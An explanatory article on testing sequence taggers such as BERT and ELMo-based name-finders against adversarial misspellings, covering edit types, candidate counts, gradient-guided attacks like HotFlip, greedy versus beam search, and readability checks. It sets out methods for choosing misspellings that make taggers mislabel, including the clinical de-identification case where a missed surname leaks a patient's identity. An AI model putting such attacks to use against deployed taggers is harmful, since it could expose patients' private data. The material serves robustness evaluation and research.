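# Testing sequence labelling models against adversarial misspellings: how to choose the misspellings and read the results

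## Sequence labelling, misspellings and the main experiment

Sequence labelling is the task of giving every word in a text one tag from a fixed list. A program that does this is called a sequence labeller, or tagger. Taggers mark which words are nouns and verbs, split sentences into short phrases, and find the names of people and places. Other language software uses these tags. Taggers do well on clean, edited text, worse on text with spelling mistakes, and worse still when somebody chooses the mistakes to fool a particular tagger. Udomcharoenchaikit, Boonkwan and Vateekul (2022), in *Towards improving the robustness of sequential labeling models against typographical adversarial examples*, measured this decline in three languages.

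### One sentence, three sets of tags

CoNLL-2003 was a competition to find names in news text, and its data became a standard test for taggers. The competition's web page, *Language-Independent Named Entity Recognition (II)*, explains the data with the example sentence "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad."

| Word | Part of speech | Chunk | Named entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.N. | NNP (proper noun) | I-NP | I-ORG |
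| official | NN (common noun) | I-NP | O |
| Ekeus | NNP | I-NP | I-PER |
| heads | VBZ (present-tense verb) | I-VP | O |
| for | IN (preposition) | I-PP | O |
| Baghdad | NNP | I-NP | I-LOC |
| . | . | O | O |

A part-of-speech tag describes a single word, and a chunk is a short phrase. Here, "U.N. official Ekeus" is a three-word noun phrase (NP), followed by a verb phrase (VP), a prepositional phrase (PP) and another noun phrase. The last column contains labels for names, which are classed as organisations, persons, locations or miscellaneous.

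A chunk or name, called a span, can run over several words. The letter I marks a word inside a span, and O marks a word outside any. In the CoNLL-2003 files, B, for "beginning", marks the first word of a span only when it directly follows another span of the same type. In the list "Baghdad Basra", Basra would get B-LOC, because otherwise the two cities would look like one place. A common variant puts B on the first word of every span, so "U.N." becomes B-ORG. Simoncini and Spanakis (2021) describe this variant in *SeqAttack*, a toolkit for attacking name-finders. Both versions carry the same information, but the choice matters when counting errors, since a tagger can get the type right and the letter in front of it wrong.

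### When a misspelling is adversarial

NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, defines an adversarial example as a test input modified to change the model's prediction while staying similar to the original. For a tagger, this means that a human reader would still give the text the same correct tags, but the model's tags change.

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues changed the phrase "Fourteen years after he bludgeoned", from the news text they used, to "Fjourteen yeaers axfter he bludgeConed". Their tagger mislabelled two of these four candidate misspellings. It tagged "Fjourteen" as a proper noun instead of a number, and "axfter" as an adverb instead of a preposition. "Yeaers" and "bludgeConed" kept their correct tags.

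The condition about the human reader is easy to accept for "yeaers". Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, cite psycholinguistic work in which people read misspelled text without much effort, sometimes without noticing the errors. The condition is harder to accept when an edit produces another real word. Swapping two letters in "from" gives "form", which is a noun or a verb taken at face value. Most readers would recover the preposition from the rest of the sentence, but tagging "form" as a noun is more defensible than making the same mistake on "axfter". Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues carry the original tags over to the misspelled text in every case, so they need no new annotation, and they restrict the edits to keep the words readable.

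Their example of why this matters is the removal of names from clinical records. Hospitals want to share doctors' notes for research, but the notes are full of names. Under the "Safe Harbor" provision of US privacy law, a hospital may treat a record as de-identified once it has removed a list of identifiers and has no actual knowledge that the rest could identify the patient. Names are the first item on that list in *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, published by the US health department (HHS). A tagger can find the names and blank them out. If a changed letter makes it tag a surname as O, the surname stays in the file and readers can still see whose file it is.

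Ordinary typing errors seem a more likely danger than deliberate sabotage, because a person who can edit a note before the software runs can usually read the name already.

There is some evidence for that. In *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes*, two ophthalmologists checked 480 visit notes that a de-identification program called Philter had processed. They found ten remaining identifiers, two of which were dates with typos, such as "3//2019". Philter uses hand-written rules rather than a sequence labelling model, but this is the same kind of failure.

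Learned taggers can also miss identifying text when only its format changes. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, trained a tagger on Dutch hospital notes, and it detected 98.9% of the identifying text in 300 held-out notes. When they changed only the format of patients' names in a set of synthetic notes, the share it detected fell by 19.2 percentage points. For a second model of the same design, trained only on synthetic notes, the largest drop was 4.6 points, from changing the capitals in caregivers' names. Reformatting a name is different from misspelling it, but a reader can still easily recognise the name in both cases. The gap between the two models suggests that the training text matters as well as the design.

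### What one wrong letter does to a word

A neural tagger first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the word. The harm from a wrong letter depends a good deal on how the tagger builds that vector.

The simplest method is a lookup table with one vector for each word in a fixed vocabulary, as in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. The table has a row for "Baghdad" but almost certainly none for "Bagkdad", so the tagger typically uses a single vector shared by all unknown words, which contains no information about cities. If the misspelling is itself a word, as when "heads" becomes "heals", the lookup returns the vector for that other word.

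Other taggers build the vector from characters, often with a convolutional network, or CNN. Such a network slides a small window along the word and computes a set of numbers at each position. With a window of three letters, "Baghdad" gives *Bag*, *agh*, *ghd*, *hda* and *dad*. Replacing the h with a k changes the middle three windows but leaves *Bag* and *dad* the same, so the new vector may be close to the old one, though this isn't guaranteed. Most such networks learn from clean text only, and Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues cite Belinkov and Bisk (2018), who found that character-based translation systems performed much worse on misspelled words.

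Subword pieces lie between the two. BERT, the language model that Simoncini and Spanakis attacked, has a vocabulary of common words and word fragments, and it splits any word outside that vocabulary into fragments. One wrong letter can change the split. A name that was one piece might become *Bag*, *k* and *dad*, each with a vector that the model learned from quite different words. The misspelled name keeps nearly all its letters, but BERT receives the vectors for the pieces rather than the letters themselves.

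### Three levels of access

Someone choosing damaging misspellings may know nothing about the tagger, may be able to run it and see its output, or may have the whole model on their own machine.

| Access | What guides the choice | Term | Name in the 2022 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Chance | Random selection | "Black-box" |
| Outputs only | The model's tags, with or without their probabilities | Output-only attack | Not tested |
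| Full | The model's parameters and gradients | Full-access attack | "White-box" |

A gradient gives how fast, and in which direction, the model's error changes as the numbers in a word's vector change. An attacker who has the gradient can estimate which misspelling will increase the error most without trying them all.

The last column of the table needs a warning, because papers use "black-box" in different senses. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues use it for random misspellings. For each word, they randomly picked a kind of edit and then an edit of that kind, without running the tagger to see what worked. Most papers use the word for an attack that does run the model to see which misspellings work. Simoncini and Spanakis define a black-box attack as one with access only to the model's confidence scores. In *Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input*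 (2023), the "black-box" attack on a name-finder is a search that keeps the misspellings which push the predicted names furthest from the true ones. The subtitle of *OASIS* (2026) still uses the term this way, for "hard-label black-box" attacks, where "hard-label" means that the model returns its answer without probabilities.

Definitions of "black-box" based on what the attacker lacks allow both readings. *Breaking BERT* (2021) describes a black-box setting as one with no knowledge of the data, the parameters or the architecture, and random typing errors meet that description. NIST allows for an attacker with "minimal, and sometimes no knowledge at all", who might be able to query the model. The difference matters when comparing scores across papers, because chosen misspellings do more damage than random ones. A tagger that does well against "black-box" misspellings in the 2022 sense may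 still do badly against a black-box attack in the usual sense.

"White-box" causes less confusion. NIST includes knowledge of the training data in it, which the gradient method does not need.

### The main experiment

The experiment uses a BiLSTM-CRF tagger with ELMo embeddings, a design from *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018). An LSTM is a network that processes a sentence word by word, keeping a running summary of the words so far. A BiLSTM runs one LSTM in each direction. The conditional random field (CRF) uses the BiLSTM's output to score whole sequences of tags, including how well each tag follows the one before it, and the tagger returns the best-scoring sequence.

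ELMo supplies word vectors that depend on the whole sentence. It comes from a pair of language models, one that predicts the next word and one that predicts the previous word, and it starts from characters, so that even a word it has never met gets a vector of its own. For the word at position *k*, the vector is a weighted sum of three layers:

$$\mathrm{ELMo}_k = \gamma\,(s_0 h_{k,0} + s_1 h_{k,1} + s_2 h_{k,2})$$

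The bottom layer, $h_{k,0}$, depends only on the word's own letters. The upper layers, $h_{k,1}$ and $h_{k,2}$, also depend on its neighbours. The weights $s$ add up to one, and the tagger learns them together with the overall scale $\gamma$. Misspelling a word changes its own bottom layer but not those of other words. In the upper layers, however, the forward model passes the change on to every later word and the backward model passes it to every earlier one, so the tagger can mislabel a correctly spelled word.

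Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues represent each word by joining three vectors end to end: 1,024 numbers from ELMo, 50 from a whole-word table (GloVe, where the language has it) and 128 from a smaller character network. The whole-word table ignores capitals, so a change of case affects the tagger only through ELMo and the smaller network. They chose this design because it uses both letters and context, and they cite El Boukkouri and colleagues (2020), whose work suggests that ELMo's character network handles spelling errors better than BERT's word pieces. If that is right, the tagger was fairly strong for its time, and a crude representation is unlikely to explain its failures.

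This design is now old. Peters and colleagues used it to reach an F1 of 92.22 on names in clean CoNLL-2003 text. F1 is a score up to 100 that combines the share of predicted names that are right with the share of true names the tagger finds. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports 93.85 for a fine-tuned large language model that rewrites the sentence with the names in brackets. The field is moving towards that method, but the gain on clean text is small and isn't evidence of how the newer model would handle "Bagkdad".

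The experiment uses three main collections of text. The English one is CoNLL-2003, which consists of Reuters news from 1996 and has all three kinds of tags. Its training part has about 204,000 words and punctuation marks, and its test part has about 46,000. According to *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, by Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, people at the University of Antwerp tagged the names by hand, but an automatic tagger produced the part-of-speech and chunk tags. For those two tasks, an answer therefore counts as correct if it matches the tagger's output, some of which is presumably wrong.

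The Thai collection, ORCHID, contains technical conference papers with part-of-speech tags. Thai script has no capitals and no spaces between words, so Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues took the word boundaries from the corpus and fed in whole paragraphs instead of sentences. They had no ready-made Thai ELMo, so they trained one on the ORCHID training text alone, whereas the original English ELMo was trained on about 30 million sentences. This gap in training data could explain a difference between the Thai and English scores as easily as the languages could. The German collection, TüBa-D/Z, also has part-of-speech tags. Its nearly two million words were too many for the experiment, so they used a sample.

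They trained each tagger three times from different random starting points and averaged the scores. Three runs are enough to reveal that a large gap in scores was only luck, but they are little help in judging small gaps. Each trained tagger then labelled the same test texts in three versions: as printed, with random misspellings, and with misspellings that a full-access attack had picked for that tagger.

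## Deciding which misspellings the test may use

Anyone testing a tagger on misspelled text first has to decide which misspellings to allow, because there is no standard list. Sperduti and Moreo found no agreed definition of a misspelling in linguistics or language technology, and the lists of error types they reviewed have from three to fourteen entries. The choice affects what the results show. Most taggers will look good if the test allows only a few mild errors, but if it allows nearly anything, some of the text will be unreadable to people too, and the tagger's mistakes on it will prove little.

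### Five edits and the rules for using them

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues used five types of edit to the letters of a word. Earlier tests had used four of these: insertion, deletion, substitution and transposition, which swaps two neighbouring letters. The team added the fifth, changes of case, because taggers rely on capital letters, especially to find names. The table shows what each edit can do to "London" under their rules. The counts assume 52 available letters, the English alphabet in lower and upper case.

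| Edit type | Example | Where it may fall | Different results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Lonqdon | Between any two letters | 256 |
| Substitution | Lomdon | Any letter except the first and last | 204 |
| Deletion | Lodon | Any letter except the first and last | 4 |
| Transposition | Lnodon | Any neighbouring pair without the first letter | 4 |
| Case change | LonDon | Any letter | 6 |

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues leave words of three characters or fewer unchanged to keep the text readable. A three-letter word has only one inner letter, and changing it often produces another word, as when "his" becomes "has". By their counts for the English test text, this rule exempts 54% of the words and punctuation marks outside names but only 11% of the words inside names. Most names therefore contain a misspelling, while many of the small grammatical words around them stay intact. *Combating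 Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) uses nearly the same rules and also exempts stopwords, which are very common words such as "with".

The first and last letters mostly stay in place because readers depend on them more than on the letters in between. Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, tracked the eyes of 40 people as they read sentences. In some of the sentences, every word of five letters or more had two neighbouring letters swapped. Swaps at the start of a word ("rpoblem") slowed reading most, followed by swaps at the end ("problme") and then swaps inside the word. Participants still answered 94% of the comprehension questions correctly, and when asked to circle any word they had not understood, 31 of the 40 circled none of the words with swapped letters.

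This is good support for fixing the first letter, but weaker support for the exception that lets a transposition move the last letter, since swaps like "Londno" slowed readers more than inner swaps did. It also covers only swaps. Warrington and colleagues cite experiments in which a word with swapped letters helped people recognise the original more than a word with replaced letters did, so substitutions may be harder to read. Their sentences also contained no misspelled names and no swaps that made another word, the cases where a tag is most at risk.

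Each word gets only one edit, which keeps it close to the original. The usual measure of closeness is edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. Some versions count a transposition as one change and others as two. Case changes fit this rule poorly because a single edit can change several letters. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues illustrate them with "Indonesia" turning into "iNDONESIA", which changes all nine letters, and the German "Laufen" turning into "laufen", which changes one. The table lists six case changes for "London" because it assumes that each edit changes one letter. If the edit always flipped the case of the whole word, "London" would have only one, "lONDON".

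### Counting the candidates

The candidate set of a word is all the misspellings that the test allows for it. For "London", more than half of these are insertions. Any of 52 letters can go into each of the five gaps between the word's letters, which gives 260 insertions. Four of these are duplicates, because doubling an inner letter gives the same string whether the extra letter goes before or after the original. For example, adding an *o* on either side of the first *o* gives "Loondon". That leaves 256 different strings. For substitutions, each of the four inner letters can change into 51 others, which gives 204.

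The five counts add up to 474, but four of the case changes, such as "LonDon", are also substitutions, because the 52 letters include capitals. The candidate set therefore has 470 members.

A computer can try all 470 on a tagger in moments. The trouble starts with whole sentences, because the choices multiply. Take six words with 256 insertions each:

$$256^6 = 2^{48} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{14}$$

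A machine that tagged a million sentences a second would take almost nine years to try all the possibilities, so an attacker needs a search method that checks only a tiny fraction of them.

How much the choice of misspellings matters depends on the tagger. A tagger that only looks up whole words treats nearly all 470 misspellings of "London" as the same unknown word, while one that reads characters receives a different input for each. Pruthi and colleagues found character-based and word-piece models more vulnerable than whole-word models for this reason, although one might expect the surviving letters to help.

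The size of the candidate set also affects random misspellings. Because Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues draw the edit type first, with equal chances for all five, a given deletion and a given insertion have these probabilities:

$$P(\text{“Lodon”}) = \frac{1}{5}\times\frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{20} \qquad P(\text{“Lonqdon”}) = \frac{1}{5}\times\frac{1}{256} = \frac{1}{1280}$$

Each deletion is 64 times as likely as each insertion. Drawing from all 474 edits at once would make deletions less than 1% of the random misspellings of "London" instead of 20%. Neither share is based on a count of people's typing errors, so a score on random misspellings depends partly on how the tester draws them. This doesn't affect the paper's main results, because the test texts there contain only insertions.

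### Which edits did most damage

An appendix to the study breaks the errors down by edit type, using random misspellings of all five types. The figures below show the percentage of words given a wrong tag by taggers trained only on clean text. The figures for names and chunks leave out words whose correct tag is O.

| Task | Insertion | Deletion | Transposition | Substitution | Case change | Words too short to edit |
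|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, English | 42.56 | 41.61 | 40.68 | 37.98 | 38.96 | 25.04 |
| Chunks, English | 17.21 | 14.39 | 16.13 | 15.32 | 11.62 | 6.31 |
| Parts of speech, English | 34.63 | 25.64 | 30.76 | 30.79 | 39.18 | 2.53 |
| Parts of speech, Thai | 44.31 | 42.72 | 44.73 | 46.91 | none | 3.30 |

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues write that insertion had the highest error rate on all the English tasks. Their figures support this for named entity recognition and chunking, but case changes caused more errors in part-of-speech tagging. In Thai, substitution had the highest error rate.

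The order for names is not very reliable. All five types lie within five percentage points of each other. The gap between insertion and deletion is 0.95 points, while the insertion figure has a standard deviation of 1.13 over the three training runs. The lead of case changes for English parts of speech looks more reliable, at about 4.5 points with standard deviations of 1.20 and 0.23. That lead is a little surprising, because the whole-word part of this tagger ignores capitals.

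The effects of insertion and case are also harder to separate than they look in the table. Of the 256 insertions for "London", 130 put a capital letter inside the word, as in "LonQdon". Some of the harm listed under insertion in the table may come from the stray capital. A tester who wanted to tell the two apart could insert only lower-case letters.

The words in the last column are spelled correctly, but a quarter of the short words in names still got a wrong tag. The tagger would have got some of them wrong in clean text too, but Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues attribute the high figure to the misspelled words nearby. The effect is small for parts of speech, presumably because the tag of a short word such as "the" depends little on the words around it.

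These are all averages over random edits. An attacker would pick the worst candidate, and the worst of 256 insertions will often do more harm than the worst of 4 deletions, even if the averages are equal. Pruthi and colleagues saw something like this with a BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. One well-chosen swap per sentence lowered its accuracy from 90.3% to 64.1%, and one well-chosen edit of any kind lowered it to 45.8%.

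### Whether the correct tag survives

None of the rules depends on what the edit produces. One of the 204 substitutions turns "London" into "Landon", which is a surname. Readers would still see a place in "She was born in Landon", but in "The committee voted for Landon", "person" is at least as good a label as "place". The test would mark a tagger wrong for choosing it.

In a test of a name-finder, turning one name into another does no harm as long as the type stays the same. In *FiRo: Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input*, Nguyen and Chen (2023) give the example of "Tom" becoming "Tim". This change can ruin a test of whether two sentences contradict each other, because the second sentence may now be about somebody else. For a name-finder, the correct tag is unchanged because Tom and Tim are both persons. The four-character rule would protect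 "Tom" in any case. *Breaking BERT* describes an attack that replaces names only with other names of the same type.

A misspelling can also turn one ordinary word into another. Adding one inner letter to "though" gives "through", and removing one gives "tough", so a single permitted edit can turn a conjunction into a preposition or an adjective. Researchers who study letter position dyslexia, a disorder in which readers mix up the order of letters, collect such pairs for their tests. *Mindful Reading* includes "sings" and "signs", and *The locus of impairment in English developmental letter position dyslexia* includes "track" and "trick". Swapping "track" and "trick" is fairly harmless here, since both words can be a noun or a verb, but swapping "sings" and "signs" is more awkward, because "signs" is often a noun and "sings" never is.

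Working out a word after its case has changed is not always enough to settle its tag. For example, "Turkey exports fell" is about a country, while "turkey exports fell" is about a bird. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues say that people can work out the original text after almost any change of case, which may be true, but their own German example has the same problem. German nouns begin with a capital, so "Laufen" is a noun (running) and "laufen" is normally a verb (to run).

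How much this distorts a score depends on how the test picks its misspellings. Hardly any of the 256 insertions for "London" are words, so random insertions will seldom cause trouble. A search for the most damaging candidate is more likely to. If "through" is among the candidates for "though", the search may well choose it precisely because it is a valid preposition.

A filter can remove many of these cases. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) argued in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, a paper on translation, that an attack exposes a fault only if the altered input keeps its meaning. One of their attacks swaps inner letters and accepts the result only if it is missing from the translation system's vocabulary. If no swap works, the program repeats the word's last letter until the result is unknown. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues mention no such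 filter. For tagging, an ordinary dictionary would catch "through" but could easily miss "Landon", so the filter would need lists of names too. It would also miss "turkey" unless it treated capital and small letters as different.

### Checking with human readers

Filters still depend on a guess about what readers see. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) say that researchers usually judge legibility by intuition. They collected people's judgements of words altered with lookalike characters, then trained models to predict those judgements. Given two altered versions of a word, their models picked the more legible one 86% of the time. A tester could use such a model to remove unreadable candidates, but it would need new training data for typing errors. It also would not help with "Landon", which is legible.

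Michel and colleagues instead had people rate how well altered sentences kept the meaning of the originals, from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning, and both well formed). As a cheaper substitute, they tried chrF, which measures how many short character sequences two texts share. On French sentences, its correlation with the human ratings was 0.586 overall but only 0.383 for sentences with swapped letters, which are the closest to the misspellings in a tagging test. A score based on shared letters will always have this weakness, since "Landon" shares as many letters with "London" as "Lqndon" does.

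The most direct check is to have people do the tagger's job. For sentiment, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports a survey of this kind with 378 adults. They correctly labelled 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the adversarial ones. Those attacks replaced whole words, which probably changes meaning more often than a typing error would, so the size of the drop may not carry over to misspellings. A tester could still use the same method, asking a few people to tag samples of both the misspelled and the clean sentences. The clean sample is necessary because people make mistakes on clean text too.

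### Tighter limits

Some researchers narrow the set of candidates so that they look more like real typing errors. Pruthi and colleagues only let a letter be replaced by one of its neighbours on a QWERTY keyboard. For "London" this cuts the 204 substitutions to about 18, depending on which keys count as neighbours. It removes oddities such as "LoZdon", but it removes "Landon" only because *a* and *o* are far apart on the keyboard. The rule doesn't limit deletions, so "though" can still become "tough".

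Another common limit is on the number of misspelled words in a text. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues set no such limit. They edit every word that is long enough, about 53% of the words and punctuation marks in the English test text, which is far more than are misspelled in ordinary writing. Michel and colleagues change at most three words per sentence, and Pruthi and colleagues change one or two characters.

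Pruthi and colleagues chose sentiment and paraphrase detection as their tasks because one or two edits don't change the correct answer. That assumption is less safe for tagging, where each tag belongs to a single word and changing one letter may be enough to change the correct tag. A low limit on misspellings still helps, because the reader can use the correctly spelled words around a doubtful one, and much of that context is lost when half the text is misspelled.

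Nguyen and Chen report scores with zero to seven misspelled words, including for name-finding on CoNLL-2003. They use a range instead of a single limit because psychologists disagree about what readers can cope with. Some studies found that mixed capitals and jumbled inner letters made no difference to readers, while others found that they sometimes stopped people from understanding the text. Nguyen and Chen also warn that the correct labels may change unnoticed when more words are misspelled. Reporting a range seems better than setting one limit, because a reader who thinks seven misspellings unfair can look at the score for two.

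### Scripts without capital letters

Without case changes, the Thai test has only four edit types, so each has a one-in-four chance of being drawn at random instead of one in five. Insertions and substitutions use Thai consonants, vowels and tone marks. The Thai and English tests therefore differ in their mix of edits as well as in language, so a small difference between their scores is hard to interpret.

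The evidence on readability is also thinner for text without spaces, such as Thai. Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2019), in *Reading without spaces*, had French speakers read sentences in which some words had swapped letters. The swaps added 67 milliseconds to the time people spent looking at a word in normal text and 83 milliseconds when the spaces were missing. An earlier study of Thai readers found no such difference between spaced and unspaced text. Mirault and colleagues attribute this to Thai readers' practice at finding words without spaces.

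Spaces also matter for the rule about last letters. Warrington and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers filled the spaces between English words with the # sign. The first letter of each word kept its special importance for readers, but the last letter lost it. Thai is written without spaces between words, so protecting the last letter may help Thai readers less than English ones.

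The Thai tagger received the corpus's word boundaries, so the missing spaces did not affect it. In practice, a program has to find the boundaries before the tagger runs, and a misspelling could make it split the text in the wrong place.

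## Choosing misspellings with full access to the model

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues used the tagger's parameters to pick the misspellings for their hardest test texts. Their attack relies on the loss, which grows as the tagger gives less probability to the correct tags. For a tagger with a CRF, the standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole correct tag sequence. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1.

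### One word at a time

The attack goes through a sentence in four steps:

1. Run the tagger and compute the gradient of the loss for each word's vector.
2. Among the unchanged words of at least four characters, take the one with the largest gradient.
3. From that word's candidate set, choose the misspelling that raises the loss most.
4. Put the misspelling into the sentence and start again, until no eligible word is left.

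This turned "Despite winning the Asian Games title two years ago" into "Dhespite wQinning the AsZian Glames tiZtle two yeaprs ago", leaving the three short words unchanged. A tagger trained on clean text put "Dhespite" in a noun phrase instead of a prepositional phrase, and "tiZtle" in a verb phrase instead of a noun phrase.

The size of a gradient in step 2 is its length as a vector. It gives the rate at which the loss would rise if the word's vector moved in the worst direction, but there may be no allowed misspelling in that direction. This matters little here, because the attack changes every eligible word and step 2 only sets the order. In a test that allowed only three misspellings per sentence, step 2 would also decide which words to change.

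Step 3 is the heart of the method. If the chosen word is number *i* in a sentence of *n* words and *C* is its candidate set, the attacker wants

$$\hat{x}^{*}=\underset{\hat{x}\in C}{\arg\max}\;\mathcal{L}(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\hat{x},x_{i+1},\dots,x_n)$$

This means trying each candidate $\hat{x}$ in place of the original, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged, and keeping the candidate with the highest loss. The loss covers the whole sentence, so a misspelling can be chosen because it makes the model mislabel a neighbouring word.

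A higher loss doesn't always mean more wrong tags. Suppose the tagger already gets one tag wrong in a sentence and gives the correct tag sequence a probability of 0.10. One candidate misspelling makes the same wrong tag more probable and lowers the probability of the correct sequence to 0.01, which adds 2.3 to the loss. Another causes a second wrong tag but lowers that probability only to 0.04, which adds 0.9. The attack chooses the first because it raises the loss more, although the second would lower the tagger's score more.

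### Estimating the loss from the gradient

"Despite" has 307 possible insertions under the study's rules, so solving step 3 exactly requires running the tagger 307 times for that word alone. The attacker can instead estimate all the losses from the gradient already computed in step 1.

Let $x$ now stand for the original word's vector and $\hat{x}$ for a candidate's vector. A Taylor expansion writes the loss at $\hat{x}$ in terms of quantities measured at $x$:

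$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{x})=\mathcal{L}(x)+(\hat{x}-x)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)+\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{x}-x)^{\top}H(\hat{x}-x)+\dots$$

Here $\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the gradient, and *H* contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes as the vector moves. If the step from $x$ to $\hat{x}$ is short, the terms after the gradient term are small. Dropping them leaves the first-order approximation:

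$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{x})-\mathcal{L}(x)\approx(\hat{x}-x)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)$$

The original loss is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the largest value on the right also has the highest estimated loss. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results.

For example, a word might have the vector (1, 0), a gradient of (0.5, −2) and three candidate misspellings. The first candidate, (0.8, 0.3), differs from the word by (−0.2, 0.3), so its estimated change in loss is (−0.2 × 0.5) + (0.3 × −2) = −0.7. The table shows all three estimates. Its last two columns show true values, which are invented for this example and assume a tagger whose loss on the original sentence is 1.

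| Candidate | Difference from the word | Estimated change | True change | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.3) | (−0.2, 0.3) | −0.70 | −0.62 | 0.38 |
| (1.1, −0.4) | (0.1, −0.4) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 1.87 |
| (0.2, −0.2) | (−0.8, −0.2) | 0.00 | 1.28 | 2.28 |

An attacker who relies on the estimates chooses the second candidate, but the third increases the loss more. The true values are based on a loss that curves upwards along the first coordinate, which adds twice the square of the difference in that coordinate to each estimate. This adds 0.02 for the second candidate, which stays close to the original in that coordinate, and 1.28 for the third. Doubling the length of a step makes this added amount four times as large, so the estimate is least reliable for the candidates furthest from the original word.

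Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues write that the approximation "can" replace the exact search to save computation, but they don't make clear which of the two they ran. If they used the approximation, their attack probably missed some of the worst misspellings, and a stronger search would lower the tagger's scores further.

### HotFlip and beam search

The approximation reached tagging from work on text classifiers. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a network that reads news stories letter by letter and sorts them into four topics. Such a network represents each character as a list with one place for every character in its alphabet, with a 1 in the place of the actual character and 0 everywhere else. Changing *a* to *b* takes away the 1 at *a* and puts one at *b*, so the estimate reduces to a difference between two entries in the gradient:

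$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_b}-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_a}$$

One run of the model and one gradient computation give this difference for every possible replacement at every position. Ebrahimi and colleagues call a replacement a flip and treat insertions and deletions as series of flips. Adding a *q* to "London" to make "Lonqdon" changes *d* to *q*, *o* to *d*, *n* to *o*, and the empty place after the word to *n*. Deleting the first *n* also takes four flips, which shift the later letters left. They divide the estimate for *N* flips by $\sqrt{2N}$ so that a long series isn't chosen merely for its length.

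The attack chose plain flips about 80% of the time and deletions twice as often as insertions. Insertions may be rare partly because of how the method scores them, so their rarity doesn't show that they do little damage. The score is a sum that treats each shifted letter as a separate replacement, although a network that slides a window along the word still processes most of those letters in their old order.

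Ebrahimi and colleagues also had to find combinations of edits that work well together. A greedy search keeps only the best version of the text after each edit, while a beam search keeps several. In an invented two-word example, misspelling A of the first word raises the loss to 2.0 and misspelling B raises it to 1.8. The best misspelling of the second word then raises the loss to 2.3 after A, but to 3.0 after B. A greedy search keeps only A and ends at 2.3, while a beam search that keeps both versions reaches 3.0.

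Using beam search with a beam width of ten and changing at most 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier give a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories. When a wrong answer needed only 50% confidence to count, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's answer from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. Greedy search did worse, especially when the wrong answer needed high confidence.

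People coped much better with the same edits. Paid annotators had a median accuracy of 87.49% on clean stories and 85.71% on altered ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues had ruled out any edit that produced a word in the classifier's vocabulary, which probably helped the annotators.

The attack on taggers uses greedy search. It draws partly on the translation attack by Michel and colleagues, who cited earlier work in judging greedy search good enough, but the news results give some reason to doubt this. Neighbouring tags also depend on each other in a CRF, so the best misspelling for one word may well depend on what happens to the next. Beam search would be a simple addition to the tagging test.

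### Large jumps between word vectors

The approximation assumes short steps, but a single typing error can move a word's vector a long way. In their news classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues found the words whose vectors were closest to those of some misspellings. "Loral", from "local", was closest to "moral", and "taln", from "talk", was closest to "tall". They selected cases in which the original word was not among the five nearest, so the examples show that such jumps happen but not how often.

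*Make Text Unlearnable* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) compares a few estimated changes in loss with the true changes. Li, Liu and Gao replaced words in training texts to stop models from learning from those texts, so they wanted to lower the loss. The estimate generally had the right sign but was far too small. In one case the loss fell by 0.0098 and the estimate was 0.0004. In two others, after further training, the loss fell by 0.37 and 0.42, while the estimates were 0.0012 and 0.038.

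Li and colleagues calculated their estimates by multiplying the gradient by the new word's vector without first subtracting the old word's vector. This shifts every estimate for a given word by the same amount, so the ranking of its replacements doesn't change. They also tested whole-word replacements, not misspellings. Estimates that are all too small are still useful to an attacker if they rank the candidates correctly, but three cases are too few to show whether they do.

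In one version of their attack, Michel and colleagues kept the steps short by allowing a word to change only into one of the ten words with the nearest vectors, partly because the approximation is more likely to hold over short steps. This restriction is less useful for misspellings, because the tester has already fixed the candidate set by spelling, and removing candidates with distant vectors could remove the most harmful ones.

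In the main study's tagger, misspelling one word also changes the ELMo vectors of its neighbours. If the attacker takes the gradient at the word's complete ELMo vector, the formula leaves out those changes, and the attacker has to run ELMo again to compute each candidate's vector. Taking the gradient earlier, where ELMo has read only the word's letters, avoids both problems. The description of the attack doesn't specify where the gradient is taken.

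The whole-word part of the vector is the same for nearly all misspellings, so it adds the same amount to their estimates. Their ranking therefore depends on the parts of the vector that come from the letters.

### Words that break into pieces

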